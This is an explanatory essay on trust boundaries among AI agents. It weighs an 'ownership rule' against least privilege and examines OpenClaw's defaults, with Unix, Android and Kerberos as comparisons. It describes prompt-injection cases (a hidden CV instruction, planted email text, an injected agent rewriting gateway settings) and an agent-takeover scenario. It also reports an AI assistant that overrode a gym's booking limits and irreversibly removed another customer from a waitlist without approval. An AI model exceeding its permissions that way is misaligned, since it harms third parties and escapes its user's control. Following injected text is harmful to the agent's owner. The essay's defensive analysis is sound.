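# Where trust boundaries should sit among AI agents that serve the same or different principals

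## The question and the ideas behind it

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to choose actions and uses software tools to carry them out, such as reading mail, changing records, booking a room or paying a bill. Companies and individuals have begun to run several agents at once, and these agents pass messages and work to each other and to agents that belong to someone else. Someone has to decide whether the receiving agent should act on each message without a check. One way to decide is to set a trust boundary. Software or a person checks the messages that cross the boundary, and agents accept the messages that stay inside it.

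Suppose Ana owns a furniture workshop. One agent keeps her calendar and another handles her mail. The calendar agent receives two requests. Her mail agent asks it to move Thursday's fitting to Friday, and her timber supplier's agent asks it for a two-hour delivery slot on Thursday. Both of Ana's agents have the same *principal*, the person or organisation that an agent serves and whose authority it uses. The supplier's agent serves a different principal, so it is a *foreign agent* to her. Under the *ownership rule*, agents of the same principal deal with each other freely, but a person must approve any dealings with foreign agents. The calendar agent therefore moves the fitting at once but needs Ana's approval before it can give the supplier a delivery slot.

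The rule is easy to implement. *SemaClaw* (2026), a paper on a system of personal agents, notes that inside one installation an agent's identity is just a name that matches an entry in a local list. An agent from another user's installation needs a credential that the receiving system can verify, and it does not get the trust given to agents in the same installation. Some working software already follows the rule, including the open-source agent OpenClaw, which draws one trust boundary for each owner.

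### Tools, gates and checks

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for Australia's industry department, describes an agent as a model inside a loop. The model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out with a tool and returns the result to the model, and the loop repeats. The model only produces text, so what an agent can do depends on the tools and accounts that its *operator*, whoever runs and configures it, has connected. An agent with write access to a calendar can cancel a meeting or reveal who is seeing whom. If it is also connected to a company's finance system and contract files, it can change contracts and approve payments.

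A *human gate* is a point where an action waits until a person approves it. Anthropic's desktop version of Claude lets users set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". The "needs approval" setting is a human gate. The other two are *policy checks*, in which ordinary software outside the model automatically allows or blocks the action.

A policy check can block an action even when a model wrongly requests it. In *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks such as paying out an expense claim, and in some trials attached an invalid proof of approval. Two models, Nemotron and Llama, issued requests to proceed in 52.1% and 54.2% of those trials. The software guarding the tool was built to refuse such requests, and it refused them all. The result therefore doesn't measure how well such checks work in the field, but it does show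 that a bad request need not lead to a bad outcome. This matters for the ownership rule, which removes the human gate between Ana's agents but doesn't specify whether a policy check should stay there.

### Who is asking, and what they may do

*Authentication* establishes who is asking, and *authorization* determines what they may do. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), guidance from the US standards agency NIST, treats these as separate functions, both needed before a system opens a resource to anyone. The ownership rule uses common ownership, a fact about who is asking, to decide what the asker may do.

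In an example from an article by O'Reilly, the technology publisher, an assistant books a meeting, summarises a financial report and emails the highlights to three people, with the help of a calendar agent, a document agent and an email agent. The logs can show which service called which, but not that anyone allowed the email agent to read the report. They lack a record of *delegation*, which means giving part of one's authority to another agent. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) makes the same point about secure connections. Even if two agents prove their identities to each other, that does not give the agent at the far end authority to act for the user who started the task.

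A properly authorized request can still be based on a false claim. Zhu and colleagues use the example of a $100 reimbursement that needs signatures from two of three approvers. An agent that passes the approval along doesn't need the right to sign it. An attacker must control two approvers to produce a valid approval, but the payment tool will then accept it even though nobody owes the money. In Ana's case, the calendar agent may have verified that her mail agent sent the request, and the mail agent may be authorized to move appointments, but the customer may never have asked for Friday.

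Engineers could give these distinctions little thought in older software. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorization in agents, designers often treated authorization as a stand-in for trust because a program that had passed the checks would behave predictably. An agent that has passed the same checks is less predictable, because its behaviour depends on what it reads.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

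*Prompt injection* is text placed in material an agent reads, which the agent then follows as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example. A recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and one candidate hides a line in their CV that instructs the model to pass it for interview. The candidate can do this without any access to the recruiter's system.

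David C contrasts this with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection entirely because databases let them keep commands separate from data. A language model receives both in one stream of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can make attacks on the model harder by training it to favour their instructions or by marking which passages are data, but he thinks it quite possible that nothing will ever stop them completely.

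The damage depends on the authority of the program that the text has misled, a problem that computer security described much earlier. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), the systems architect Norm Hardy told a "nearly true story" about a compiler, a program that translates code, at the timesharing company Tymshare. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics there, and the company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. When one user named the billing file, which the user had no permission to overwrite, the compiler used its own permission to overwrite it and destroyed the billing records.

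Hardy concluded that the problem arose because the compiler "serves two masters". It had authority from both the user who ran it and the company, and it had no way to specify which authority it meant to use for a given file. A *confused deputy* is a program with legitimate authority that is induced to act for someone who lacks that authority. Hardy's remedy was to have the user give the compiler a token instead of a file name. The token both identified the file and carried permission to write to it.

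David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies because the fix that worked for compilers can't be applied inside a model. He recommends that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to that party's, a principle that came out of an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. For example, if the mail agent asked to move the fitting on Ana's calendar because of something in an email from the supplier, its request would deserve no more trust than one from the supplier's own agent. The ownership rule would allow the request, so the supplier could get by email what Ana would have had to approve if the supplier's agent had asked directly.

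### Three meanings of "same principal"

So far, "same principal" has meant that both agents belong to Ana. The phrase can mean that two agents have the same legal owner, serve the same user, or act under the same grant of authority, which is the permission someone gave for a particular task. Ana is both legal owner and user, which is probably why the rule looks so natural for personal agents. But her two agents hold different grants, because she allowed one to answer mail and the other to arrange appointments.

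In a company that runs agents for hundreds of employees, the meanings no longer coincide. Qian, Fang and Li (2026), in *MPAC*, a proposed protocol for coordinating agents, describe Alice and Bob, two engineers on the same team. Alice's agent is fixing a security bug in the login code while Bob's agent rewrites the same files to remove duplication. Both agents have full edit access, and neither engineer has authority over the other's agent. Qian and colleagues count this as a case with several principals. Reid and colleagues would place it under "singular governance", because one organisation controls every agent involved. Both classifications are reasonable, but the ownership rule leads to opposite results depending on which one a company adopts.

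Few companies would want an agent that serves the head of payroll to answer an agent that serves a trainee, but a trust boundary based on legal ownership would require it to. Telling the model to be discreet is weak protection. Reid and colleagues cite tests in which models summarising meetings among several parties leaked private information about 40% of the time, despite explicit privacy instructions.

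Applying the rule per user solves the payroll problem but doesn't address the third meaning. Alice might let one agent file expenses and another review a contract from an outside firm. The two agents share an employer and a user, but her permission to review the contract doesn't extend to spending money. An agent can also have several principals at once. Anthropic lists Claude's principals as Anthropic itself, the operators who build products on the model, and the people who use those products. A shop's service agent answers to both the shop and the customer it is helping, so there is no yes-or-no answer to whether it and the customer's own agent serve the same principal.

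### The case for the rule

There are good reasons for the rule, especially where one person is both owner and user. Nobody gains when Ana's mail agent misleads her calendar agent, but somebody often gains when one company's agent misleads another's. Reid and colleagues list familiar examples, such as an agent that misstates its position to win a bargain, or one that builds up trust over many dealings and defects when the stakes are highest. Qian and colleagues add that a principal can settle disagreements between its own agents, but nobody can do this for agents of independent principals unless the principals agree on an arbiter beforehand.

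Ana also bears the loss, such as a missed fitting, if her agents fail each other. Because she bears that loss, chose the agents, and decides how much to rely on them, she has reason to check them about as much as she should. A supplier whose agent could damage her calendar has much less reason to check it properly.

Control also changes at the organisation's boundary. When one organisation governs all the agents, it sets their goals and permissions, controls the systems they run on, and can stop any of them. Once an agent's action crosses into another organisation, neither side's monitoring covers the whole chain of actions, and undoing a binding commitment requires the other side's cooperation or a contract dispute. It therefore makes sense to require a person's approval before the step that is hardest to reverse.

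The ownership rule also requires fewer approvals. Say Ana's agents hand work to each other forty times a day and hear from outsiders twice. If everything needed her approval, she would get forty-two requests a day, but under the ownership rule she would get two. Fewer requests may improve safety as well as convenience, since Reid and colleagues warn that people who face a stream of them start to approve by reflex. The natural place to test that worry is the record of human approval in coding agents.

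Some of this argument, however, is really an argument for automatic checks. Qian and colleagues timed three agents reviewing code together. The job took about 132 seconds when a person relayed between the agents one at a time, and about 27 seconds when the agents declared their plans to a coordinating program using MPAC, a protocol for agents with different principals. A company can therefore have fewer interruptions without assuming anything about who owns which agents.

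The most defensible version of the rule keeps such checks in place. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) proposes letting one person's agents talk to each other by default, through a message broker that the owner controls. The agents can find approved peers, exchange structured messages and delegate work that runs in isolation, but they cannot read each other's full memory, use each other's tools, receive each other's credentials or change each other's permissions. The owner can cut off any agent.

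### What common ownership does not establish

Every argument for the rule concerns the owner's interests, losses, ability to shut agents down, or attention. But the calendar agent needs information about the agent that sent the request. Common ownership leaves four questions about that agent open, and these are the tests to apply to any real case.

It does not establish that the other agent is uncompromised. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other government cyber agencies, describes a hypothetical company whose agents have come to rely on a procurement agent. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to that agent and inherits its access to contracts and payments. The logs look normal because every action runs under a trusted name. The general warning is that if one agent fully trusts another, whoever compromises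 the second can affect the first. Network engineers had reached this conclusion before agents came along. Rose and colleagues tell organisations to grant no trust on the basis of ownership alone and to treat their own environment as no safer than any other, because otherwise an attacker who gets past the outer defences can move freely inside.

It also does not establish that the agent reads only trusted text. Ana owns her mail agent, but other people write the mail it reads, so a stranger's message can steer the agent without any break-in. Owners may also misjudge where their own system ends. A company that built a service for human customers may assume that all the agents in it are its own, but Reid and colleagues caution that customers may start sending agents in their place.

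Even without an attacker, an agent may not do what its owner wants. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to a news report about an AI assistant that a user had asked to book gym classes. The assistant changed the gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list, which the user had not approved and the assistant could not reverse. The person who lost a place was a stranger, which weakens the argument that owners bear their own losses.

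Finally, an agent may not need all the authority of another agent with the same owner. In O'Reilly's example, a payer asks a bookkeeping agent to make a payment, and the bookkeeping agent asks a banking agent to send the money. Only the banking agent needs access to the bank. Security engineers call this *least privilege*, which means giving each program only the authority its job requires. Least privilege limits the damage from the other three failures by limiting the *reach of a compromise*, which is everything an attacker can read or do after taking over one agent. A malicious email can disrupt Ana's Thursday schedule even if her mail agent can only propose changes to appointments, but it can reach her bank account if her agents share one set of credentials.

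## OpenClaw: one trust boundary for each owner

OpenClaw is open-source software that lets people run one or more personal agents on their own computers. The programming education site freeCodeCamp describes it as a gateway between chat apps, such as WhatsApp and Telegram, and AI agents. The *gateway* is a program that runs all the time, passing each message from the apps to an agent and sending back the reply. It also stores the settings, the credentials and a transcript of every conversation. Ana could run her mail agent and her calendar agent on one gateway and write to both from her phone.

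OpenClaw's *Security trust model* draws one trust boundary around each gateway, which serves either a single operator or a team whose members trust each other. Users who might attack one another need separate gateways, ideally under separate operating-system accounts or on separate machines. A team can give its members different roles on a shared gateway, but the developers warn that these roles are guardrails for collaboration and do not isolate one member from another.

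According to OpenClaw's *Security*, an unknown person who writes to the agent on most chat channels gets a pairing code, and the agent doesn't process the message until the operator approves the sender. This check is looser than the one in the ownership rule because the operator approves each sender once, rather than each dealing. After that, the developers treat everyone who can message an agent as sharing its authority to use its tools. If Ana approves her timber supplier, the supplier can ask for a delivery slot but also for the names of her other customers, and by default the gateway won't require her approval again.

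### What agents on one gateway can do

A *session* is one conversation that an agent holds with a person, with a group or for a scheduled job. A *sandbox* is an enclosed environment that limits which files and programs an agent can reach. According to the September 2026 documentation, any agent that has OpenClaw's session tools and runs outside a sandbox can list, search and read every session on the gateway, and can send messages to the other agents. Operators have to turn on sandboxing themselves, according to OpenClaw's documentation from May.

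By default, agents can also run commands on the gateway's machine without anyone's approval, which the developers call "YOLO mode". The developers say this default is intentional, for setups with one trusted operator.

OpenClaw's defaults therefore allow more access between agents than the ownership rule requires. The message broker from the previous section would let Ana's agents exchange requests without reading each other's memory. On a default gateway, her calendar agent can ask her mail agent about Thursday's fitting, but it can also read everything customers have discussed with the mail agent.

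As of June, according to OpenClaw's *Session tools*, the gateway labels messages from other sessions as not coming from the user, which distinguishes another agent's message from one of Ana's. The receiving agent is supposed to treat the labeled messages as data. This only works if the model follows the label, so the label has the limits that David C described for marking passages as data.

### How the defaults changed during 2026

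Agents had much less access to each other at the start of the year. In February, OSV's *OpenClaw session tool visibility hardening and Telegram webhook secret fallback* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, recorded a moderate vulnerability in the session tools. The tools gave sessions more access than some operators intended, so people who shared an agent could have seen each other's transcripts. The developers added a visibility setting that defaulted to "tree", which let a session see only itself and any sessions it had started. That was still the default in June.

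The developers then widened the default access between sessions twice. After the first change, described in OpenClaw's *v2026.8.2 Release Notes* (2026), an unsandboxed session could reach all other sessions of the same agent, but the limits between agents stayed. In OpenClaw's *v2026.9.2* (2026), they extended the default to every session on the gateway and turned on messaging between agents. They said they wanted agents to be able to cooperate without the operator having to enable two settings first. Operators who had never changed those settings got the wider access when they upgraded, and the developers warned about this near the top of the release notes. The defaults were the same in October.

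By September, the project was thus treating as normal the behaviour it had fixed as a vulnerability in February. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the February entry already rated the practical risk as low where there was only one agent or where everyone was trusted, and the developers tell everyone else to use separate gateways. But operators whose users didn't fully trust each other used to get some protection automatically, and now they have to know that the default is unsuitable.

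OpenClaw seems to have loosened its default for commands earlier. An April copy of its *Exec approvals* calls running commands without approval "now the default".

OpenClaw also changed its description of who belongs inside the boundary. A March copy of its *Security Policy* has a section headed "One-User Trust Model" and recommends one user per machine. The May documentation also assumed a single user. Both allowed a company team to share an agent if the agent handled only company business. By September, OpenClaw's main statement of the model gave "a team whose members trust each other" the same standing as a single operator.

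The wider wording matters more because the defaults are also wider. When Ana is the only user, an agent that reads every transcript reads about her own affairs and those of the people who write to her. On a team's gateway, it may read about a colleague's affairs, so the problem of the head of payroll and the trainee returns even if neither would attack the other.

### Settings that narrow the boundary

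Operators can restrict all of this. OpenClaw's *Configuration* and the September release notes describe the main settings, most of which are only partial restrictions.

| Setting | What it restricts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Session visibility: "all", "agent", "tree" or "self" | Which sessions an agent's tools can reach | "Agent" can include other users' conversations with the same agent |
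| List of agents allowed to deal with each other | Both the sender and the receiver must be on the list | An empty list allows every pair |
| Access between agents turned off | Ordinary messages and reading across agents | Under "all" or "tree", an agent can still reach helper sessions that it started |
| Send-only list for one agent | Which agents it may send requests to | It can still read other agents' sessions if visibility stays at "all" |
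| Sandbox | What the sandboxed agent can reach | Agents outside the sandbox can still read its transcripts |
| Command approval | Commands wait for a person, or the gateway refuses them | The check doesn't cover everything a script may load |

Some of these settings are easy to get wrong. Deleting an agent can empty the list of allowed agents, and an empty list permits every pair of agents. An empty send-only list, however, blocks all ordinary messages from the agent it belongs to.

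The send-only list is the closest OpenClaw comes to a boundary based on what each agent needs. Ana could let her mail agent send requests to her calendar agent and receive the answers without letting it read the calendar agent's history. The calendar agent could have an empty list, so it answers requests but never starts a conversation with another agent.

Operators who want stricter initial settings can use the ready-made configuration in OpenClaw's *Hardened baselines*, which blocks commands, removes the tools for messaging other sessions and limits each agent to its own sessions. OpenClaw's *Safer than YOLO* describes an option less strict than blocking commands, an automatic reviewer that can approve low-risk commands one at a time and refers doubtful ones to a person. The developers recommended it for companies but did not make it the default.

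At least one owner restricts access among their own agents. *Agent-to-Agent Communications*, a guide on a personal website, describes a setup in which only the main agent can list sessions and read transcripts. The others can send messages to a few fixed recipients. These limits are meant to stop an attacker who compromises a secondary agent from finding the agent that handles email or reading its transcripts.

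Even careful settings offer limited protection. Most of them govern the session tools, but the transcripts are also ordinary files that any program with access to them can read. An agent that can run commands outside a sandbox may therefore be able to read them without the session tools. For stronger isolation between agents, the May documentation recommends separate operating-system accounts or separate machines. The developers recommend the same for people who don't trust each other.

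### What the project does not count as a vulnerability

The project closes many security reports without changing anything. In early February, OpenClaw's policy listed prompt injection attacks as out of scope. By March, the developers had made an exception for injections that get past a login, a tool policy, a sandbox or another documented boundary. They also reject reports that one operator can see another's data on a shared gateway, or that a plugin does harm after a trusted operator has installed it. Since September, they have rejected reports about the open access between agents too.

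These refusals follow from the trust model. Under that model, a vulnerability is a way to cross a boundary without permission, and an agent that reads another agent's transcript on the same gateway hasn't crossed one. Suppose a stranger's email gets Ana's mail agent to have her calendar agent cancel a week of fittings. Both agents stayed within their settings, so the project would probably close a report of the incident, even though Ana lost a week's work.

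The definition is useful for a project that has no budget for paying researchers and receives many reports from AI scanners. It also makes clear what the developers promise. But it makes the number of accepted vulnerabilities a poor guide to an owner's risk, since the most likely kind of harm may never be counted.

OpenClaw's developers advise operators to decide first who can talk to an agent, then where it can act, and to "assume the model can be manipulated". They say most failures are simple cases in which someone messaged the agent and it did what they asked. In the May documentation, they suggest having an agent without powerful tools read web pages, emails and attachments and pass a summary to the main agent. This puts a trust boundary between two agents of the same owner, though a summary can still carry a planted instruction.

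The project did accept one flaw, which shows how far its developers take this view. OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026), published in May, concerns a tool that lets an agent change the gateway's own settings. Only the owner can have an agent use it. Software outside the model was supposed to block changes to sensitive settings, using a list that the developers maintained by hand. The developers did not update the list as fast as OpenClaw gained new settings, so a model manipulated by prompt injection could change how the gateway ran commands, forwarded credentials or connected to the network, and the changes could survive a restart.

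In version 2026.4.23, the developers replaced the list of blocked settings with a list of allowed ones. Agents may now change a few settings, mainly those for prompts and the choice of model, and the gateway rejects every other change. New sensitive settings are therefore protected unless someone deliberately allows agents to change them.

The project rated the flaw as high severity even though only the owner could reach the tool. According to OSV's entry, this is because OpenClaw's security model does not treat the agent as a trusted identity. That is hard to reconcile with the ownership rule. If Ana's software shouldn't trust her mail agent to act for her when it changes a setting, her calendar agent has no obvious reason to trust it when it asks to change her appointments. The potential damage differs, which may justify a lighter check for appointments, but common ownership is no more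 evidence that the mail agent can be trusted in one case than in the other.

The repair is also limited, because an agent that can run commands outside a sandbox normally runs them under the account that owns the settings file, which gives it another way to change the settings. The guard is most useful to operators who have also restricted commands.

### How group size affects the damage

A calculation shows what an owner risks by letting agents trust each other. Suppose Ana's workshop has grown and she runs 20 agents, each with an illustrative 1% chance of being compromised in a given month. Suppose also that an attacker who takes over one agent always takes over all the others in its group.

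An agent stays safe for the month only if every member of its group does. Let *p* be the monthly chance of compromise and *g* the group size. The chance that the whole group stays safe is (1 − p)^g, so the chance that a given agent is exposed is 1 − (1 − p)^g. With *n* agents in groups of equal size, the expected number exposed is

n(1 − (1 − p)^g)

The table shows the result for three arrangements. The last column assumes that a compromised agent has a 10% chance, rather than a certainty, of taking over each other member of its group, and that the agents it takes over don't take over any others.

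| Arrangement of 20 agents | Expected number exposed per month, certain spread | Expected number exposed per month, 10% spread |
|---|---|---|
| One open group | 3.6 | 0.57 |
| Four groups of five | 1.0 | 0.28 |
| All isolated | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Splitting the agents up reduces the size of the loss but doesn't make a first break-in any less likely. In all three arrangements, the attacker has an 18% chance of getting at least one agent directly. In the open group, Ana loses all 20 agents in 18% of months and none in the other 82%. With four groups, she usually loses five in a break-in.

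When *p* is small, the formula is roughly *n* × *p* × *g*, so the expected loss grows in proportion to group size. The best argument for the ownership rule is that owners choose and look after their own agents, and the formula can help test it. Suppose Ana's care cuts each agent's monthly risk from 1% to 0.25%. In one open group, the expected number exposed is then about 1.0, the same as for carelessly run agents in groups of five. Good ownership can therefore offset a larger group only if it cuts the risk per agent by about the same factor as the group size increases.

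The assumption that a compromise will always spread is nearly right for some harms and too pessimistic for others. With OpenClaw's September defaults, an attacker who controls one unsandboxed agent with session tools can read every transcript on the gateway without persuading any other agent. To make the other agents act, the attacker has to get them to follow a message or find a way in through the machine they share. That may fail, though in a later case agents in one company did recruit each other.

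The formula also assumes that compromises are independent, but one owner's agents often run on the same model and software, and may read the same poisoned web page. In the extreme case, all 20 are compromised together in 1% of months and none are in the rest. The expected number of compromised agents per month is then 0.2 however they are grouped, so separating them gains nothing. Real agents probably fall between this case and full independence, so the formula overstates the benefit of smaller groups. Running different models in different groups could recover some of that benefit.

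The calculation treats all agents as equally exposed and equally valuable, but an agent that reads strangers' email is more likely to be attacked, and one that can make payments is worth more to an attacker. Keeping those two apart may matter more than the number of groups, which favors drawing boundaries by task. The formula also leaves out the benefits of cooperation. Isolating all twenty agents gives the smallest expected loss but prevents them from arranging a delivery together.

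### From the user to the program

Operating system designers faced a similar choice. Unix, which researchers at Bell Labs began developing in 1969, put the trust boundary around each user. A running program normally carries the user ID of the person who started it. When the program tries to open a file, the system compares that ID with the file's owner and permissions. If Ana and Bob share a Unix machine, Bob's programs can't read her private files. But every program Ana starts has her full authority, so even a game can delete her financial records.

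Android, Google's operating system for phones, uses the same mechanism to separate apps from each other. It is built on Linux, a system modelled on Unix, and gives each app its own identity number. Each app also has a private storage area that other apps can't read, so a torch app can't read a banking app's private files even though the same person installed both. An app needs permission to use the phone's location or contacts, and the system asks the person to grant it. Apps can still work together through defined channels, where the receiving app controls which requests it accepts.

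The boundary moved because the likely source of harm had changed. Early Unix machines had many users, who mostly ran programs that they, their colleagues or the administrator had written, so the likely threat was another user. A phone usually has one user and dozens of programs from companies the user knows little about. A boundary around the user would not separate those programs from each other.

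OpenClaw's defaults resemble those of Unix. The developers use separate accounts and machines to keep people apart, but let one operator's agents share files, transcripts and the ability to run commands. Yet an owner with 20 agents is in much the same position as the owner of a phone. Like apps, the agents all serve one person but differ in what they do and where their input comes from. Even a well-chosen agent needs a boundary more than a well-chosen app does, because of prompt injection.

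The comparison with phone apps is imperfect because most apps are useful alone, whereas people run several agents largely so that the agents can combine what they know. Ana would therefore lose more from complete isolation than a phone user would. Android's defined channels suggest a compromise in which her agents exchange particular requests and keep everything else private, much as OpenClaw's send-only list allows.

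Android also had an exception that resembled the ownership rule. Apps signed by the same developer could ask to share one identity number, which gave them access to each other's files. Google deprecated the option in Android 10, released in 2019, saying that shared numbers caused unpredictable behaviour in the part of the system that installs and manages apps. It told developers to use the ordinary channels for communication between apps, even when both apps were their own.

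## Kerberos realms and Active Directory forests

Android separates the programs on one device. Organisations with thousands of machines have a larger version of the problem, because each server must decide whether to trust requests from computers across the network. For decades, many of these organisations have grouped machines by owner, with one set of rules inside the group and another at its boundary. Their systems are therefore a useful test of the ownership rule.

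### Tickets and key servers

Kerberos is a protocol for proving identity on a network. Engineers at MIT developed it in the 1980s, and *The Kerberos Network Authentication Service (V5)* (Neuman, Yu and colleagues, 2005) specifies version 5. An organisation that uses Kerberos registers its users and servers in a *realm*. The realm's *key server* stores a secret key for each of them. A user's key can be derived from their password.

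The key server confirms users' identities to other servers by issuing *tickets*. A ticket for a file server contains the user's name and a temporary key, encrypted with a secret key that only the key server and the file server hold. If the file server can decrypt the ticket, the key server must have made it.

Suppose Ana's workshop runs a realm and she wants a drawing from its file server. When she logs in, the key server sends her computer a general ticket, which the computer can exchange for other tickets during the day. The computer presents the general ticket to the key server and gets back a ticket for the file server, along with a copy of the temporary key. It then encrypts the current time with the temporary key and sends the result to the file server with the ticket. Someone who copied the ticket from the network couldn't encrypt the time, because they wouldn't have the key.

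All of this happens even though Ana owns both machines. Kerberos is stricter than the ownership rule in two ways. It doesn't accept a computer's network address, or what its operating system reports, as proof of who is using the computer. A valid ticket also doesn't authorize anything, so the file server still has to decide whether Ana may open the drawing. Neuman and colleagues warn developers not to treat a ticket as permission.

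Kerberos's weak point is the key server, which holds every key, so whoever controls it can make a ticket in anyone's name. Attackers later used a similar attack against cloud services, forging sign-in statements.

### A request across three realms

Suppose Ana's timber supplier and a haulier also run realms, and Ana wants to use the haulier's booking server. The workshop shares a key with the supplier, and the supplier shares a different key with the haulier, but the workshop and the haulier share no key.

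A shared key lets one realm's key server make tickets that the other realm's key server can open. Red Hat's guide *Setting Up Cross Realm Authentication* explains that this trust runs in one direction by default, so the supplier can accept users from the workshop without the workshop accepting users from the supplier. Trust also passes along a chain, which is called *transitive trust*. If the supplier accepts the workshop's users and the haulier accepts the supplier's, the haulier can accept the workshop's too.

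Ana's computer asks the workshop's key server for a ticket to the haulier's realm. The workshop has no key for that realm, so its server issues her a ticket to the closest realm it does share a key with, the supplier's. The supplier's key server opens that ticket and issues one for the haulier's key server, which then issues a ticket for the booking server.

| Issuer of the ticket | Key that seals it | User named | Intermediate realms listed |
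|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop's key server | Shared by workshop and supplier | Ana at the workshop | None |
| Supplier's key server | Shared by supplier and haulier | Ana at the workshop | None |
| Haulier's key server | Booking server's own key | Ana at the workshop | Supplier |

The last column shows the *transited* field, which records the path. A key server adds the realm that issued the ticket it has just received, unless that is the user's home realm, and never adds its own. The haulier's key server therefore writes the supplier's name, so a dishonest supplier can't leave itself out.

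The supplier can lie about everything else. Its key server can make the ticket in the table's second row without any request from Ana or the workshop, and the haulier's key server cannot detect this. The booking server would then receive a ticket with Ana's name and the usual path. The supplier could also name a user at a bank that has never dealt with any of them, and invent a list of respectable realms that the request supposedly passed through. As Neuman and colleagues point out, trusted names in the list guarantee nothing, because an untrusted key server may have invented the list.

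The booking server is ultimately responsible for checking the path. It can leave the check to the haulier's key server, which marks the ticket to show its approval. If the mark is missing, the booking server must check the path itself or refuse the ticket. The standard discourages intermediate realms from checking. This arrangement leaves the decision to the organisation that would suffer from a mistake, and no person has to approve each request. The haulier could, for example, let the supplier vouch for the workshop's staff but not for anyone at a bank.

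Organisations accept chains of trust because they save work. Linking every pair of twenty realms directly would require an administrator to set up and maintain 190 links. If the realms form a tree, 19 are enough. But each intermediate realm is another party that can falsify a user's identity. In one of Red Hat's examples, a request from a company's development realm to its production realm passes through four others, and any of them could vouch for a developer who does not exist.

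Chains also make it harder to cancel access. A key server can stop accepting a stolen general ticket once someone reports the theft. But if the thief has already used it to get a ticket for another realm, the new ticket keeps working until it expires, unless someone reports the theft to that realm too.

### What "speaks for" means

Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992), researchers at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, worked out the logic behind such chains in *Authentication in Distributed Systems*. Their logic uses two basic expressions. "A says s" means that the system can proceed as though A had made the statement s. "B speaks for A" means that if B says something, the system can believe that A says it too. A and B can be people, machines, keys or groups. For example, Ana's password key speaks for Ana because a message made with that key counts as hers.

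The relation chains. Suppose C speaks for B, and B speaks for A. If C says s, then B says s, and therefore A says s. The formal proof is also short. Lampson and colleagues write "B and A jointly" as B ∧ A, and define "B speaks for A" as

B = B ∧ A

In words, a statement from B alone already counts as a statement from both. If C = C ∧ B and B = B ∧ A, then

C ∧ A = (C ∧ B) ∧ A = C ∧ (B ∧ A) = C ∧ B = C

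so C speaks for A.

Under another rule, which covers delegation, B speaks for A if A says so. Anyone who already speaks for A can also authorize others to speak for A. The rule doesn't reduce authority as it is passed on, so the tenth party in a chain can say anything in A's name that A can.

In these terms, a key server speaks for everyone in its realm, because it can certify one of its own keys as belonging to any of them. Lampson and colleagues openly accept that an authority trusted to identify someone can also act as that person. If the haulier treats the supplier's key server as speaking for the workshop's, the supplier's key server also speaks for Ana.

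The theory has a weaker expression, *quoting*, for a message that someone passes on. If the supplier quotes Ana, the haulier learns only that the supplier says that Ana says s, and the supplier may be mistaken or lying. Much of the trouble with AI agents comes from mixing up the two expressions. When Ana's mail agent tells her calendar agent that a customer wants Friday, the accurate record is "the mail agent says that the customer says Friday", but under the ownership rule the calendar agent can act as though Ana had asked for Friday herself.

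Lampson and colleagues also mention a qualified version of "speaks for" that applies only to certain statements, such as requests to read a particular file. Under this version, Ana's mail agent could speak for her about appointments but not about payments.

### Limiting which names a realm may vouch for

Another way to contain a dishonest authority is to limit the people it can identify. Lampson and colleagues arrange authorities in a tree that matches the hierarchy of names. DEC's authority identifies people at DEC, MIT's identifies people at MIT, and a common authority above them links the two. If a parent could speak for everything below it, the top authority could speak for everyone in the world.

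Their rules prevent this by making each check start with the party doing the checking and move outward. A user at DEC identifying someone at MIT goes up to the common authority and then down to MIT. The DEC user relies on the common authority for names at MIT, but not for names at DEC, because DEC's own authority is nearer. An attacker who takes over the top of the tree can therefore deceive DEC about outsiders but not about its own staff. DEC can remove that risk for MIT by setting up a direct link, but it then has another key to maintain.

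The same limit would help the haulier. Suppose it employs 100 people and deals with three firms of 100 people each. If it accepts every identity that the supplier's key server confirms, an attacker who controls that server can pose as any of 400 people, including the haulier's own managers. If it instead lets that server confirm only the supplier's staff, the attacker can pose as just those 100 people, none of whom is likely to have much authority at the haulier. The drawback is that Ana can no longer reach the booking server through the supplier.

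An earlier design from the same laboratory avoids that drawback by letting each party know others by the path that leads to them, rather than by one official name. *A Global Authentication Service without Global Trust* (Birrell, Lampson and colleagues, 1986) describes a service meant to cover billions of users without anyone having to trust all of it. In the paper's example, a user at DEC contacts a user at IBM. Each directory along the way passes the message on and labels it with the place it came from, so the IBM user gets a path to the sender that runs up from IBM's directory to the shared one and down through DEC.

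In this system, the haulier would know Ana as "the person the supplier calls the workshop's Ana". The supplier could still invent such a person, but it couldn't impersonate the Ana the haulier knows through a direct link with the workshop, because that Ana would have a different path. Anyone who gives access to a path trusts every directory on it and no others. Two organisations that distrust the directory between them can bypass it with a key of their own, but they have to exchange that key outside the system.

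Birrell and colleagues published their design before they had built the service. Lampson and colleagues built a system with name limits six years later, but most companies encountered these problems through Microsoft's software.

### One organisation, one forest

Active Directory is Microsoft's system for managing the accounts and machines on a Windows network. It uses Kerberos, and its *domains* are roughly equivalent to realms. A domain's key server runs on a *domain controller*, which also stores the domain's accounts. A *forest* is a group of domains that share some settings, and a company can put all its domains in one forest.

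The trust arrangements resemble the ownership rule. When an administrator adds a domain to a forest, Active Directory automatically creates a two-way, transitive trust that connects the new domain to all the others. An administrator has to set up a trust between two forests deliberately, but only once, much as an OpenClaw operator approves each new sender once.

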